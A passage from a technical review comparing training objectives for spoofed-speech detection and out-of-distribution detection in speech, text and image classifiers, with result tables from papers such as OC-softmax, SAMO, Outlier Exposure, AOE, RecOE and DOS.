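All three losses did well on known attacks, and a designer looking only at the development set would have had little reason to prefer one. On the evaluation set, OC-softmax had less than half the error of ordinary softmax. The results for individual attacks are less one-sided:

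| Attack | OC-softmax | AM-softmax | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A07 | 0.12% | 0.22% | 0.37% |
| A08 | 0.18% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| A09 | 0.12% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| A10 | 1.14% | 0.63% | 1.18% |
| A11 | 0.12% | 0.02% | 0.37% |
| A12 | 0.47% | 0.53% | 0.43% |
| A13 | 0.22% | 0.27% | 0.69% |
| A14 | 0.69% | 0.51% | 4.98% |
| A15 | 1.40% | 0.69% | 5.43% |
| A16 | 0.33% | 0.51% | 0.22% |
| A17 | 9.22% | 13.45% | 23.48% |
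| A18 | 0.90% | 4.27% | 0.20% |
| A19 | 0.90% | 0.86% | 1.34% |

OC-softmax had the lowest error on only three of the 13 attacks. Ordinary softmax beat it on five, and AM-softmax beat it on seven. Much of its overall lead comes from A17, the hardest attack for every loss. Without A17, the average error per attack is 1.27% for softmax, 0.72% for AM-softmax and 0.55% for OC-softmax. Without A17 and A18, AM-softmax has a lower average error than OC-softmax, at 0.39% compared with 0.52%.

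OC-softmax was better at avoiding large failures. Apart from A17, its worst result was 1.40%, compared with 4.27% for AM-softmax and 5.43% for softmax. Zhang, Jiang and Duan attribute the uneven results of the other two losses to overfitting to the attacks in training, which is plausible. Someone who can't predict the next attack would probably accept slightly higher errors on easy attacks to avoid large failures on others.

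However, the paper reports no repeated runs, and chance affects results considerably in this field. *Audio Anti-spoofing Using a Simple Attention Module and Joint Optimization* (2022) cites earlier work in which the random starting weights alone substantially changed spoofing detectors' results.

### A known class with several clusters

Genuine speech is itself varied. Suppose the known inputs form two clusters, at −3 and 3 on a line. The smallest interval that encloses both is centred at 0, where there are no known inputs, so a detector that scores by distance from the centre rates an input at 0 as the most normal. A deep network can avoid this by merging the clusters in its features, but it may also map inputs from between the clusters to the same place.

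Ding, Zhang and Duan, two of whom had worked on OC-softmax, object to that method in *SAMO* (2022) because recordings of different speakers naturally form separate clusters, and an unseen attack may fall between them. Noise and transmission add to the variety. *Impact of Channel Variation on One-Class Learning for Spoof Detection* (2021) suggests that they may spread even genuine speech over a wider range of angles, in which case a tight margin could do harm.

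SAMO gives each of the 20 speakers in the training set a centre, called an attractor, which is the average of the features of that speaker's genuine recordings. The loss has the same form as OC-softmax, but it uses the cosine with the speaker's own attractor for genuine speech and with the nearest attractor of any speaker for spoofed speech. Training therefore pushes spoofs away from all the attractors. In use, the detector compares a recording with earlier recordings of the claimed speaker if it has any, and otherwise with the nearest training attractor.

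Ding and colleagues compared the losses on a newer network and averaged three runs, using the part of the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set with speakers who had earlier recordings:

| Loss | Average EER | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.74% | 1.25% |
| OC-softmax | 1.25% | 1.17% |
| SAMO, no earlier recordings | 1.09% | 0.91% |
| SAMO, with earlier recordings | 1.08% | 0.88% |

OC-softmax still outperformed softmax across repeated runs, but by less than in the original test, and the best softmax run matched the OC-softmax average. SAMO's further gain depends on how often its attractors are recomputed. Ding and colleagues recomputed them every three epochs (passes through the training data). Recomputing them every epoch raised the error to 1.33%, and every ten epochs to 2.36%, both worse than OC-softmax with its single centre. Knowing the speaker made almost no difference, so it isn't clear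 how much of the gain comes from modelling speakers.

*A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) describes another extension, a version of OC-softmax with an added term that spreads the known spoofs out so that they cover more of the space outside the genuine region. Standard OC-softmax allows outliers to differ from each other but does not push them apart.

### One "fake" label or one for each attack

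If spoofed recordings don't form a single class, one could also give each attack its own label. The network would not have to treat different attacks as alike, and learning to tell them apart might give it finer features. Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing* with a detector built on wav2vec 2.0, a large network pre-trained on unlabeled speech. They trained two versions on ASVspoof 2019, one with all attacks labeled "fake" and the other with a separate label for each attack.

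The merged label did better on every new dataset. The EER was 8.33% with the merged label and 18.51% with separate labels on the deepfake part of ASVspoof 2021, and 11.19% and 13.45% respectively on In-the-Wild, a collection of deepfakes from online platforms. Separate labels impose more structure on the outliers because the network has to gather each known attack into a recognisable group, and a new attack belongs to none of these groups.

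The labels may not be the only difference between the two detectors in this comparison, because the merged-label detector was a publicly available model, while Garg and colleagues trained the detector with separate attack classes themselves. They also averaged the scores of those classes, which may dilute a strong match to one attack.

In a second experiment, they trained both versions themselves and adapted the detector to new conditions using a few labelled recordings. With five examples per class, separate labels did much better on the original dataset (0.72% against 6.24%) but worse on the 2021 deepfakes (12.68% against 7.12%). With 100 examples, separate labels did better on In-the-Wild (15.22% against 18.56%). Separate labels therefore seem to help when the attacks are familiar or there are enough examples of the new ones, and the merged label seems safer otherwise.

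### How the speech results stand now

OC-softmax had the lowest error rate of any single system on its test in 2020, at 2.19%, but that is no longer a strong result. *One-Class Knowledge Distillation for Spoofing Speech Detection* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.22% on the same evaluation set for an ordinary binary classifier built on wav2vec 2.0. Better features reduced the error far more than the change of loss had.

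Low error on the 2019 attacks is also weak evidence of low error on newer ones. Garg and colleagues tested AASIST, the network that Ding and colleagues had used, and found an EER of 0.99% on the 2019 data but 44.57% on In-the-Wild, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even the version with wav2vec 2.0 had an EER of 22% to 39% on a newer collection that varies the language, speakers and recording conditions.

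The idea of enclosing genuine speech has held up better than the particular loss. Lu and colleagues used their binary classifier as a "teacher" and trained a smaller "student" network to reproduce its internal features on genuine speech only. The detector measures how closely the two networks' features match. Spoofed speech tends to produce a mismatch because the student was never trained to reproduce the teacher's features on it. The detector did slightly worse than the teacher alone on the 2019 attacks (0.39% against 0.22%) but better on the 2021 deepfakes (2.27% against 2.85%) and In-the-Wild (7.68% against 10.48%).

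The teacher had learned its features using spoofed examples, which probably matters. Garg and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to genuine speech using features from a network trained to recognise speakers, and got an EER of 19.42% even on the 2019 data. A good imitation may reproduce exactly the features that identify a speaker.

Results can differ between laboratories by more than any of these gains. On the 2021 deepfakes, the wav2vec 2.0 classifier of Lu and colleagues had an error rate of 2.85%, while a public model with the same design, tested by Garg and colleagues, had an error rate of 8.33%.

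*Collapse, Not Invariance* (Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much chance affects results by comparing plain cross-entropy with seven objectives meant to give a detector better-structured features. The comparison used 113 training runs and five test collections of speech. No objective kept an advantage across networks, collections and random seeds. One of the seven was almost identical to cross-entropy, because its extra term had a tiny weight. Its average EER was 57.5% with one seed. With another it was 30.7%, compared with 34.9% for cross-entropy, which a paper based on that single run could have reported as a 12% improvement.

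Four of the 24 runs with the main network also collapsed, producing nearly the same features for every recording. One of them used an objective that placed no constraint on the features. Nobody had been looking for collapse in these runs, and their error rates of around 50% looked like ordinary poor performance.

Lysikova and colleagues did not test OC-softmax or SAMO, and they trained for at most four epochs, which left all their detectors with high error rates. Their results are therefore a reason to distrust small differences from single runs, but not direct evidence against one-class losses. The three-run comparison by Ding and colleagues is still better support for OC-softmax than the original experiment, though it covers only the 2019 attacks.

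### From speech to text

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) applies the hypersphere loss to language models, to detect unfamiliar text given to a model that summarises or translates. Such a model computes a feature vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Earlier detectors averaged these vectors and then measured the average's distance to the known data.

Averaging token features can hide the difference between known and unknown texts. Suppose each known text has two tokens, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each unknown text has two tokens, with features near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The average for either text is close to (0, 0). AP-OOD instead learns a vector w and gives more weight to tokens whose features point in its direction. With w = (1, 1), the dot products of w with the two tokens' features are about 2 and −2 in a known text, and both about 0 in an unknown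 one. If most of the weight goes to the token with the highest dot product, the known text scores about 2 and the unknown text about 0.

AP-OOD uses many such vectors w_j. For each, it compares the text's weighted value with that of the training data, and it sums the squared differences to get d². Without outliers, training minimises the average d² on known texts minus Σ log ‖w_j‖². The second term keeps training from setting every w_j to zero, which would make all the distances zero. With outliers, the loss is that of hypersphere classification, which is d² for known texts and −λ log(1 − exp(−d²)) for outliers, where λ is the outliers' weight.

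For a model that summarises BBC news articles, AP-OOD without outliers had an average FPR95 of 4.67% on four sets of unknown text, compared with 27.84% for Deep SVDD. Nearly all of the improvement was on news from other publishers, the sets most like the training data. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, AP-OOD's rate was 12.88% and Deep SVDD's was 74.20%. Deep SVDD also encloses the known class, so the gain comes from a better summary of each text. Translation remained difficult, with an average FPR95 of 70.37% for AP-OOD, only a little below the 77.08% of a simple score based on the translation model's own confidence.

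Hofmann and colleagues then added as many as 10,000 outliers from a large collection of web pages. More outliers improved detection in the summarisation task, and AP-OOD did better than Deep SAD and a binary classifier at every number of outliers they tried. AP-OOD also combines tokens differently from those methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. They warn that the choice of outliers determines the shape of the boundary, which may not suit the unknown texts that arrive in use.

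## Objectives that add the unknown class to an ordinary classifier

The speech detectors above only had to accept or reject a recording. An image classifier also has to choose among K classes, and its class probabilities give a detector extra information. By 2022, researchers had four main ways of training such a classifier on outliers: a background class, Outlier Exposure, an energy margin, and a binary discriminator that shares the classifier's network.

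### Four losses

All four keep the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, for a known input with label y. They differ in what they add to it and in how they treat outliers. Leaving out the weights on the added terms, the losses are:

| Method | Known input with label y | Training outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Background class | −log p_y | −log p_(K+1) |
| Outlier Exposure | −log p_y | −(1/K) Σ log p_k |
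| Energy margin | −log p_y + max(0, E − m_in)² | max(0, m_out − E)² |
| Shared discriminator | −log p_y − log q | −log(1 − q) |

A background class gives the network one more output, and the softmax covers all K + 1 of them.

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, keeps the K outputs and trains the network to give every class equal probability on outliers. With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is lowest, at 2.30, when all the probabilities are equal, and it is 4.15 when one class gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each.

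Dhamija, Günther and Boult used the same uniform target in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) and added a loss term on the length of φ(x), the feature vector that enters the last layer. The term is max(0, ξ − ‖φ(x)‖)² for known inputs and ‖φ(x)‖² for outliers, so it pushes known features to a length of at least ξ and shrinks outlier features towards zero. If the last layer has no bias terms, a zero feature vector gives all K classes equal probability, so shrinking the outlier features also moves their predictions towards the uniform target. This reverses the geometry of hypersphere classification, since the outliers gather at the centre.

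The energy method, from Liu and colleagues in 2020, uses a quantity that the softmax ignores. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k),

where f_1 to f_K are the network's outputs. Adding 3 to every output leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 3. The network can therefore signal "known" or "unknown" through the overall level of its outputs and choose a class through the differences between them. Training pushes the energy of known inputs below m_in and that of outliers above a higher value, m_out. Without these margins, the network could keep lowering the loss forever by moving the energies apart.

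The shared discriminator also has K + 1 outputs, but the last one goes through its own sigmoid to give q, the probability that the input is known. Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced it as a simple baseline. The classifier and the discriminator affect each other only through the layers they share. The discriminator doesn't need class labels, so it can also learn from unlabelled known inputs. When only 10% of the known training images had labels, the shared discriminator worked better than Outlier Exposure.

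### The scores these losses imply

An optimal binary discriminator outputs p(i|x), the probability that an input x is known rather than a training outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived what a classifier learns from each of the other losses, again assuming unlimited data and a flexible enough network. Let p(y|x,i) be the probability that a known input x has label y.

With a background class, the optimal probability of a known class y is p(i|x)·p(y|x,i), and the background class gets the remaining 1 − p(i|x). A detector can score an input by one minus the background probability:

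s1 = p(i|x).

It can also use the highest probability among the K known classes:

s2 = p(i|x) · max p(y|x,i).

For Outlier Exposure, consider all the training examples at x. A share p(i|x) of them are known inputs, with labels distributed according to p(y|x,i), and the rest have a target of 1/K for every class. The average loss is therefore −Σ t_k log p_k, where

t_k = p(i|x)·p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K.

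Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the network learns p_k = t_k. Its highest probability is

s3 = p(i|x) · [max p(y|x,i) − 1/K] + 1/K.

Between the margins, the energy terms average to p(i|x)(E − m_in)² + (1 − p(i|x))(m_out − E)². This is lowest at E = p(i|x)·m_in + (1 − p(i|x))·m_out, so the optimal energy falls steadily as p(i|x) rises. Ranking inputs by low energy is therefore equivalent to ranking them by s1, which means the energy method and the binary discriminator have the same ideal ranking.

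The three scores can disagree. Here are two inputs to a classifier with ten classes:

| Input | Probability of being known | Top class probability | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| B | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.440 | 0.496 |

Both s1 and s2 rank A as more known, but s3 ranks B higher. Subtracting 1/K reduces A's top class probability by a fifth and B's by only a tenth, so s3 gives more weight to the classifier's confidence than s2 does. This difference shrinks as the number of classes grows, and with more than 46 classes, s3 would also rank A higher.

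### Why class information reduces dependence on the outliers

Of the two quantities in these scores, only p(i|x) depends on the training outliers. The class probabilities p(y|x,i) depend on the known data alone.

If the unknown inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training outliers, s1 is the best possible ranking, and adding class information can only make it worse. If they come from a different distribution, s2 can help, because it is high only when the discriminator and the classifier both give high probabilities. Suppose the discriminator from the earlier example, which trained on scanned invoices, gives a photograph of an apple a 0.99 probability of being known. If the classifier's highest class probability is only 0.55, for "dog", s2 is 0.54, well below the score of a clear photograph of a dog.

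Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with house numbers as the only training outliers and CIFAR-10 as the known data. The shared discriminator separated the house numbers perfectly, but its FPR95 averaged 72.95% on seven other kinds of unknown image, and it accepted all the uniform noise. Switching from s1 to s2 reduced the average to 46.27%, and the model then rejected all the noise.

This works only if the classifier is unsure about the unknown inputs. When CIFAR-100 was the known data, the classifier was confident on uniform noise too, so both scores accepted all of the noise as known. The average improved only from 82.08% to 78.66%.

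### Known inputs that are hard to classify

Class information can make detection worse when some known inputs are ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that identifies which country issued a 1-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other side looks the same everywhere. If a photograph shows the common side, the best the classifier can do is give each of the K countries a probability of 1/K.

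If the training outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure gives them the target 1/K for every country. This is also the ideal prediction for the common side of a coin, so the two get the same s3. If half of the coin photographs show the common side, a threshold that accepts 95% of coins also has to accept every poker chip, and the FPR95 is 100%. The scores s1 and s2 separate the two, because the common side has an s1 of 1 and an s2 of 1/K, while a poker chip scores 0 on both.

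Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers' predictions were much less confident on these photographs than on other images of known classes. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated them from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. These classifiers were not trained on outliers, but Outlier Exposure relies on the same uncertainty to detect unknown classes.

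*Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) had already described this problem and proposed using the size of the outputs to solve it. With three classes, outputs of (5, 5, 5) and (−5, −5, −5) both give each class a probability of one third, but their exponentials sum to 445 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The paper adds a term to cross-entropy that encourages large outputs for known inputs and small ones for outliers. An ambiguous known input can then have equal class probabilities and still differ from an outlier in the size of its outputs. The energy method uses the same information, and gives these two sets of outputs energies of −6.1 and 3.9.

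### Comparing the losses on the same network

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the same type of network with each loss to find out how much the choice matters. They used CIFAR-10 as the known data and nearly nine million OpenImages photographs, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images, as the outliers. The table gives the FPR95 on unseen OpenImages photographs and on two other kinds of unknown image, along with the average over seven kinds that don't include OpenImages.

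| Detector | Score | OpenImages | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, no outliers | top probability | 63.71% | 60.43% | 47.87% | 53.01% |
| Separate discriminator | s1 | 0.00% | 83.79% | 6.21% | 23.49% |
| Shared discriminator | s1 | 0.04% | 77.50% | 4.65% | 19.56% |
| Shared discriminator and classifier | s2 | 0.61% | 58.80% | 8.56% | 16.00% |
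| Background class | s1 | 0.05% | 72.00% | 2.36% | 18.83% |
| Background class | s2 | 1.65% | 55.16% | 7.51% | 16.52% |
| Energy margin | energy | 1.44% | 65.60% | 10.39% | 18.59% |
| Outlier Exposure | s3 | 3.46% | 54.05% | 9.58% | 15.20% |

The separate discriminator rejected every OpenImages photograph at this threshold but accepted 83.79% of CIFAR-100 images, while random scoring would accept 95%. The discriminator's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.586, compared with 0.896 for a plain classifier trained without outliers.

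Even Outlier Exposure improved on the plain classifier by only about six percentage points on CIFAR-100. Its large average gain came mostly from easier images. On house numbers, classrooms, faces and two kinds of noise, the average FPR95 was 51% for the plain classifier, 3% for the separate discriminator and 2% for Outlier Exposure. On the other two sets, CIFAR-100 and 80 Million Tiny Images (the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn), the plain classifier averaged 57%, the separate discriminator 75% and Outlier Exposure 48%. Here the separate discriminator did worse than the plain classifier, which used no outliers.

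Sharing a network with the classifier reduced the discriminator's average FPR95 from 23.49% to 19.56%. A likely reason is that the classifier has to learn features of the objects themselves, such as wings and wheels, which the discriminator can then use. Sharing also reduced the average FPR95 of the classifier's top class probability from 53.01% to 29.34%, although the classifier's own loss never included an outlier.

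Most of the combined detector's gain came from the better discriminator. Pairing the shared discriminator with the separately trained plain classifier and using s3 gave an average of 15.96%, practically the same as with the shared classifier. Pairing two separately trained networks gave 21.40%.

The order changed when CIFAR-100 was the known data. The background class with s1 had the lowest average FPR95 (31.14%), and even the separate discriminator (32.50%) did better than Outlier Exposure (35.03%). The classifier was only about 77% accurate here, so many known images probably had low top probabilities. A threshold that accepts 95% of the known images must then be low, which lets in more unknown images. Outlier Exposure still had a higher AUROC, which averages over thresholds, than the separate discriminator (0.904 compared with 0.843).

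Averaged over five combinations of known data and outliers, the background class, the shared discriminator and Outlier Exposure had FPR95s between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for a plain classifier. No method was best in all five. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 with either a background class or a shared discriminator when the designer doesn't know what unknown inputs to expect.

Changing the outliers mattered more than changing the loss. Replacing OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images as the source of outliers lowered the shared discriminator's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images from 77.50% to 24.70%. Using s2 then lowered it only slightly further, to 24.15%. This fits the theory that class information helps little when the training outliers resemble the unknown inputs.

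### Lower accuracy under changed conditions

A classifier should often still give an answer when conditions change, such as when a dog is wearing a raincoat. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with Outlier Exposure, using the TIN-597 photographs as outliers. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes under changed conditions.

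Tests on ordinary images can miss most of this harm. With the same type of network and the same outlier set, *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on standard CIFAR-10 images only from 95.06% to 94.63%.

In theory, Outlier Exposure does not change the predicted class, because it only mixes the class probabilities with a uniform distribution over the K classes. But the differences between classes can become too small for a real network to preserve. Suppose a badly blurred photograph has a probability of 0.02 of belonging to a known class, and an ordinary classifier gives it 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". With ten classes, the ideal output under Outlier Exposure is 0.114 for "dog", 0.102 for "cat" and 0.098 for each other class, so an error of little more than 0.01 can change the predicted class.

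The other three methods avoid this in principle. The ideal class probabilities under the energy loss and the shared discriminator remain 0.8 and 0.2, and a background class gives the same result if one ignores its extra output and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In practice, outliers still change the features the classifier uses. Li and colleagues tested only Outlier Exposure, so it would take a separate experiment to find out whether the other methods keep their accuracy under changed conditions.

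### Softer targets for outliers

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target for a different reason. They argue that its "over-softening" discards useful information about how outliers relate to the known classes. Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs and trucks, and one of its training outliers is a school bus. The bus looks much more like a truck than a cat, but the uniform target gives all three classes the same probability.

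Their method, AOE, uses the network's own prediction as the target after dividing its outputs by a temperature T. If the outputs for the bus are 4 for "truck", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the network gives "truck" a probability of 94%. At T = 4, the target becomes 54% truck, 26% dog and 20% cat, which is less confident but keeps the order. With D as a measure of the difference between two distributions, the loss on an outlier is

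D(softmax(f/T), uniform) + D(softmax(f), softmax(f/T)).

The first term makes the target more even, and the second pulls the prediction towards the target. Training adjusts T along with the network and keeps it between 1 and 10.

This loss still reaches its minimum of zero only when all the class probabilities are equal, as in ordinary Outlier Exposure. The targets also become more even as the predictions do. Any advantage must therefore come from how training approaches that minimum and what the network learns during it. Wan and colleagues argue theoretically that flattening the predictions too much hurts detection, but their argument relies on an upper bound on the separation between known and unknown inputs. Reducing that upper bound doesn't prove that the actual separation is smaller, so the experiments are better evidence.

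They used the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark and measured FPR95 on near and far unknown inputs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 48.17% | 31.72% | 54.80% | 58.70% | 54.82% | 35.43% |
| Outlier Exposure | 19.84% | 13.13% | 30.73% | 54.82% | 52.55% | 35.18% |
| Extra outlier class (OCL) | 22.64% | 14.44% | 30.49% | 51.10% | 51.64% | 34.30% |
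| AOE | 17.44% | 10.62% | 30.09% | 46.12% | 50.83% | 33.08% |

AOE did better than Outlier Exposure in every column, but mostly by no more than two or three percentage points. Its accuracy on known images was also slightly higher. Learning the temperature seems to matter less than softening the targets, since a fixed temperature of 4.5 had already lowered the CIFAR-10 figures to 18.70% and 11.35%.

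The improvement over a plain classifier on near inputs is much larger for the CIFAR datasets than for ImageNet-200. T2FNorm, which uses no outliers, had an FPR95 of 25.25% on far inputs for ImageNet-200, well below the values for all four methods in the table.

### Separate subspaces for known inputs and outliers

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecOE, a method that uses the network's features instead of its class probabilities. RecOE learns two small sets of directions in feature space, one describing how known inputs vary and the other how training outliers vary.

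For each set, the method scales the feature vector to length 1, subtracts the average for that type of input, and projects the result onto the directions. The reconstruction error is the squared length of what the projection leaves out. With E_in and E_aux as the errors for the known and outlier directions, the score is

S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x).

Suppose there are three features, both averages are zero, known inputs vary along the first axis, and outliers vary along the second. A known input at (0.8, 0.1, 0) has E_in = 0.01 and E_aux = 0.64, so it scores 0.63. An outlier at (0.1, 0.8, 0) scores −0.63. A new kind of input at (0, 0, 0.8) fits neither set and scores 0, well below the known input's 0.63, so the detector can reject it even though it doesn't resemble the training outliers.

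Training keeps the classifier's cross-entropy loss and adds three terms. The first lowers each input's error on its own set of directions. The second, max(0, m − E), applies a penalty when the input's error E on the opposite set is below the margin m. The third discourages overlap between the two sets.

In these experiments, RecOE reduced the average FPR95 of Outlier Exposure from 13.76% to 4.36% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.94% to 36.32% on ImageNet-1K. Accuracy on known images stayed about the same. These gains are much larger than AOE's, although the two papers used different networks and outlier sets.

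Modelling the outliers contributed little to this result. On ImageNet-1K, a version that used only the known directions had an FPR95 of 38.18%, less than two percentage points worse than the full method, while a version that used only the outlier directions had 76.61%. This supports the idea behind one-class objectives, that the structure of the known class is more useful to learn than that of the outliers.

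The gain also depends on the data. Shen and colleagues ran another test with 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and 800 others as the outliers. RecOE lowered FPR95 only from 69.17% to 63.57%, and AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.808. RecOE was better at the 95% threshold but ranked known and unknown inputs less well overall. In their main ImageNet-1K comparison, Mahalanobis++, a distance score that needs no outliers, had an FPR95 of 49.54%. It did better than Outlier Exposure and, on far inputs, slightly better than RecOE.

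A faster version freezes the whole network and trains only the two sets of directions. Its FPR95 on ImageNet-1K was 46.78%, and each pass through the data took about a tenth of the time. Because the classifier doesn't change, this version cannot cause the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found.

### A background class and a discriminator for medical images

Rare known classes also cause errors, because a network trained on only a few examples of a disease may respond to it almost as it would to a disease absent from its training data. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) addresses this problem by combining a background class with a shared discriminator.

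Their network has three classifiers, each with K + 1 outputs, and a binary discriminator, all using the same features. The classifiers differ in how strongly they favour rare classes. If π_c is the share of training examples in class c, the loss for an input of class y is

log(1 + Σ exp(f_c − f_y + τ log(π_c/π_y))),

where the sum covers all classes other than y. The setting τ is 0, 1 or 2. If class c is 50 times as common as class y, τ = 1 adds log 50, or 3.9, to f_c in the loss. Training then has to raise the output for the rare class further above the common one. With τ = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy.

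The final score averages two estimates of the probability that an input is unknown, one given by the discriminator and one by the mean background probability of the three classifiers. Both estimates are close to s1, so the score makes little use of the classifiers' confidence in particular diseases.

Anudeep and Sundaresan used everyday photographs from ImageNet as the training outliers. With photographs of the retina as the known data, they averaged the AUROC over seven runs:

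| Unknown input | Outlier Exposure | MARVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 0.927 | 1.000 |
| Cross-sectional retinal scans | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| Wide-field retinal photographs | 0.498 | 0.999 |
| Corrupted images | 0.688 | 0.958 |
| Unseen eye conditions | 0.536 | 0.599 |

MARVEL was nearly perfect at rejecting everyday photographs and retinal images from other kinds of equipment. It barely did better than chance on eye conditions missing from its training data, accepting 91% of them at the 95% threshold. This failure is not apparent from its average AUROC of 0.911, but it may matter most to a clinic that wants to catch unfamiliar diseases.

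Everyday photographs can teach a network that an image isn't a retina, but not how one eye disease differs from another. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an earlier detector for skin diseases whose training outliers were other skin diseases, each with its own label. It summed the outlier classes' probabilities to decide whether a disease was unknown, and did much better than methods that merged those classes into one. Separate outlier labels had usually done worse in the speech experiments, so their value seems to depend on whether the known outliers share features with the new ones.

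## Choosing, generating and collecting training outliers

Experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the choice of training outliers can matter more than the choice of loss. The outliers can come from a large pool of collected data, from a generator, or from the inputs that the system receives in use.

### Hard outliers and why they crowd together

Training on many of the outliers in a large pool improves the network little, because it already rejects them with confidence. Outlier mining therefore trains on the candidates that are hardest for the current network to reject. ATOM, which Chen, Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the network to score the candidates and keeps those with low background-class probabilities. These outliers look most like known inputs, so training on them should tighten the boundary around those inputs.

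Similar images tend to get similar scores, so the hardest candidate outliers may all be of one kind. Suppose a dog-and-cat detector has 1,000 candidates, 100 from each of ten kinds. If the wolves have background probabilities around 0.5 and all the other candidates are above 0.8, the 100 hardest candidates are the 100 wolves. Training on them tightens the boundary next to the dogs but may leave it loose everywhere else.

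In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in TI-300K, a pool of 300,000 small photographs. They sorted the pool into six clusters of similar images and found that ATOM's rule picked almost twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another. In a separate test, outliers drawn evenly from all six clusters gave much better detection than the same number from a single cluster. This test exaggerates the problem, because ATOM's uneven selection still included more than one cluster.

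POEM, by Ming, Fan and Li (2022), varies which outliers it selects by keeping a probability distribution over possible boundaries. Each round, it draws one boundary from this distribution and picks outliers close to it. The outliers it picks therefore tend to differ between rounds while the boundary's position is still uncertain.

### One outlier from each cluster

DOS, short for diverse outlier sampling, enforces variety directly. For each batch of 64 known images, it computes the network's features for a larger set of candidates. It scales every feature vector to length 1 so that length, which partly reflects the network's confidence, doesn't influence the clustering. DOS then uses k-means to group the candidates into 64 clusters and takes the candidate with the lowest background probability from each. The network trains on these 64 outliers together with the 64 known images.

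With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Jiang and colleagues compared ways of selecting outliers from two pools and averaged the FPR95 over six kinds of unknown image:

| Selection | TI-300K | Shrunken ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.9% | 7.6% |
| Hardest first (ATOM's rule) | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| POEM | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| DOS | 24.4% | 3.2% |

On the smaller pool, both ATOM's rule and POEM did worse than random selection. POEM uses an energy loss and the other three use a background class, but random selection with an energy loss also did better than POEM, at 37.7%.

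The gain from DOS varies by test set. Compared with random selection, it lowered FPR95 from about 40% to about 9% on two sets of shrunken scene photographs, but raised it from 54.9% to 59.6% on Places365, another collection of scenes. The clustering algorithm also matters, and a poor choice can do worse than random selection. In a test with ten ImageNet classes as the known data, FPR95 was 20.7% with k-means, 28.5% with random selection and 38.4% with agglomerative clustering, which builds clusters by merging smaller ones.

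DOS spreads training over the kinds of outlier in the pool, but it can't supply a kind the pool lacks. Random selection from the ImageNet pool did far better than DOS with the TI-300K pool (7.6% compared with 24.4%). A designer who can get a broader pool should probably do that before working on the selection rule.

### Why more kinds of outlier should help

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, give a theoretical argument for diversity. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the M training examples, a detector's error in use is at most

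training error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/2M) + β.

The reducible error should vanish as training approaches the best detector for the training data. The complexity term measures how flexible the family of networks is, and β is proportional to the lowest error that any network in the family could achieve in use.

The shift error depends on the choice of outliers. It is the largest disagreement, on inputs in use, between an ideal detector and any detector that does as well as possible on the training data. If the only training outliers for a dog-and-cat detector are invoices, some of the detectors that do as well as possible will accept every fox. Adding foxes to the outliers eliminates those detectors. Eliminating detectors can't increase the largest disagreement, so the shift error falls or stays the same.

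This shows that an upper bound on the error does not rise, which is weaker than showing that the error itself falls. Training produces one detector from the set, and that detector may already have been good before foxes were added to the training data. The theorem is therefore compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that adding a class of anomaly can worsen detection of others. The proof also relies on networks of unlimited depth. Such networks can fit any labels on any sample, so the complexity term doesn't shrink with more data and the bound gives no useful numerical limit on the error.

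The experiments are more persuasive. When Yao and colleagues cut the ImageNet pool to a tenth of its size but kept all 1,000 classes, detection on CIFAR-100 stayed about as good. When they kept the pool at that smaller size and cut the number of classes to 100, every method they tested became clearly worse.

### Mixing outliers

Collecting more kinds of outlier is expensive, so Yao and colleagues make new ones by averaging pairs of existing ones, pixel by pixel:

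new outlier = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂.

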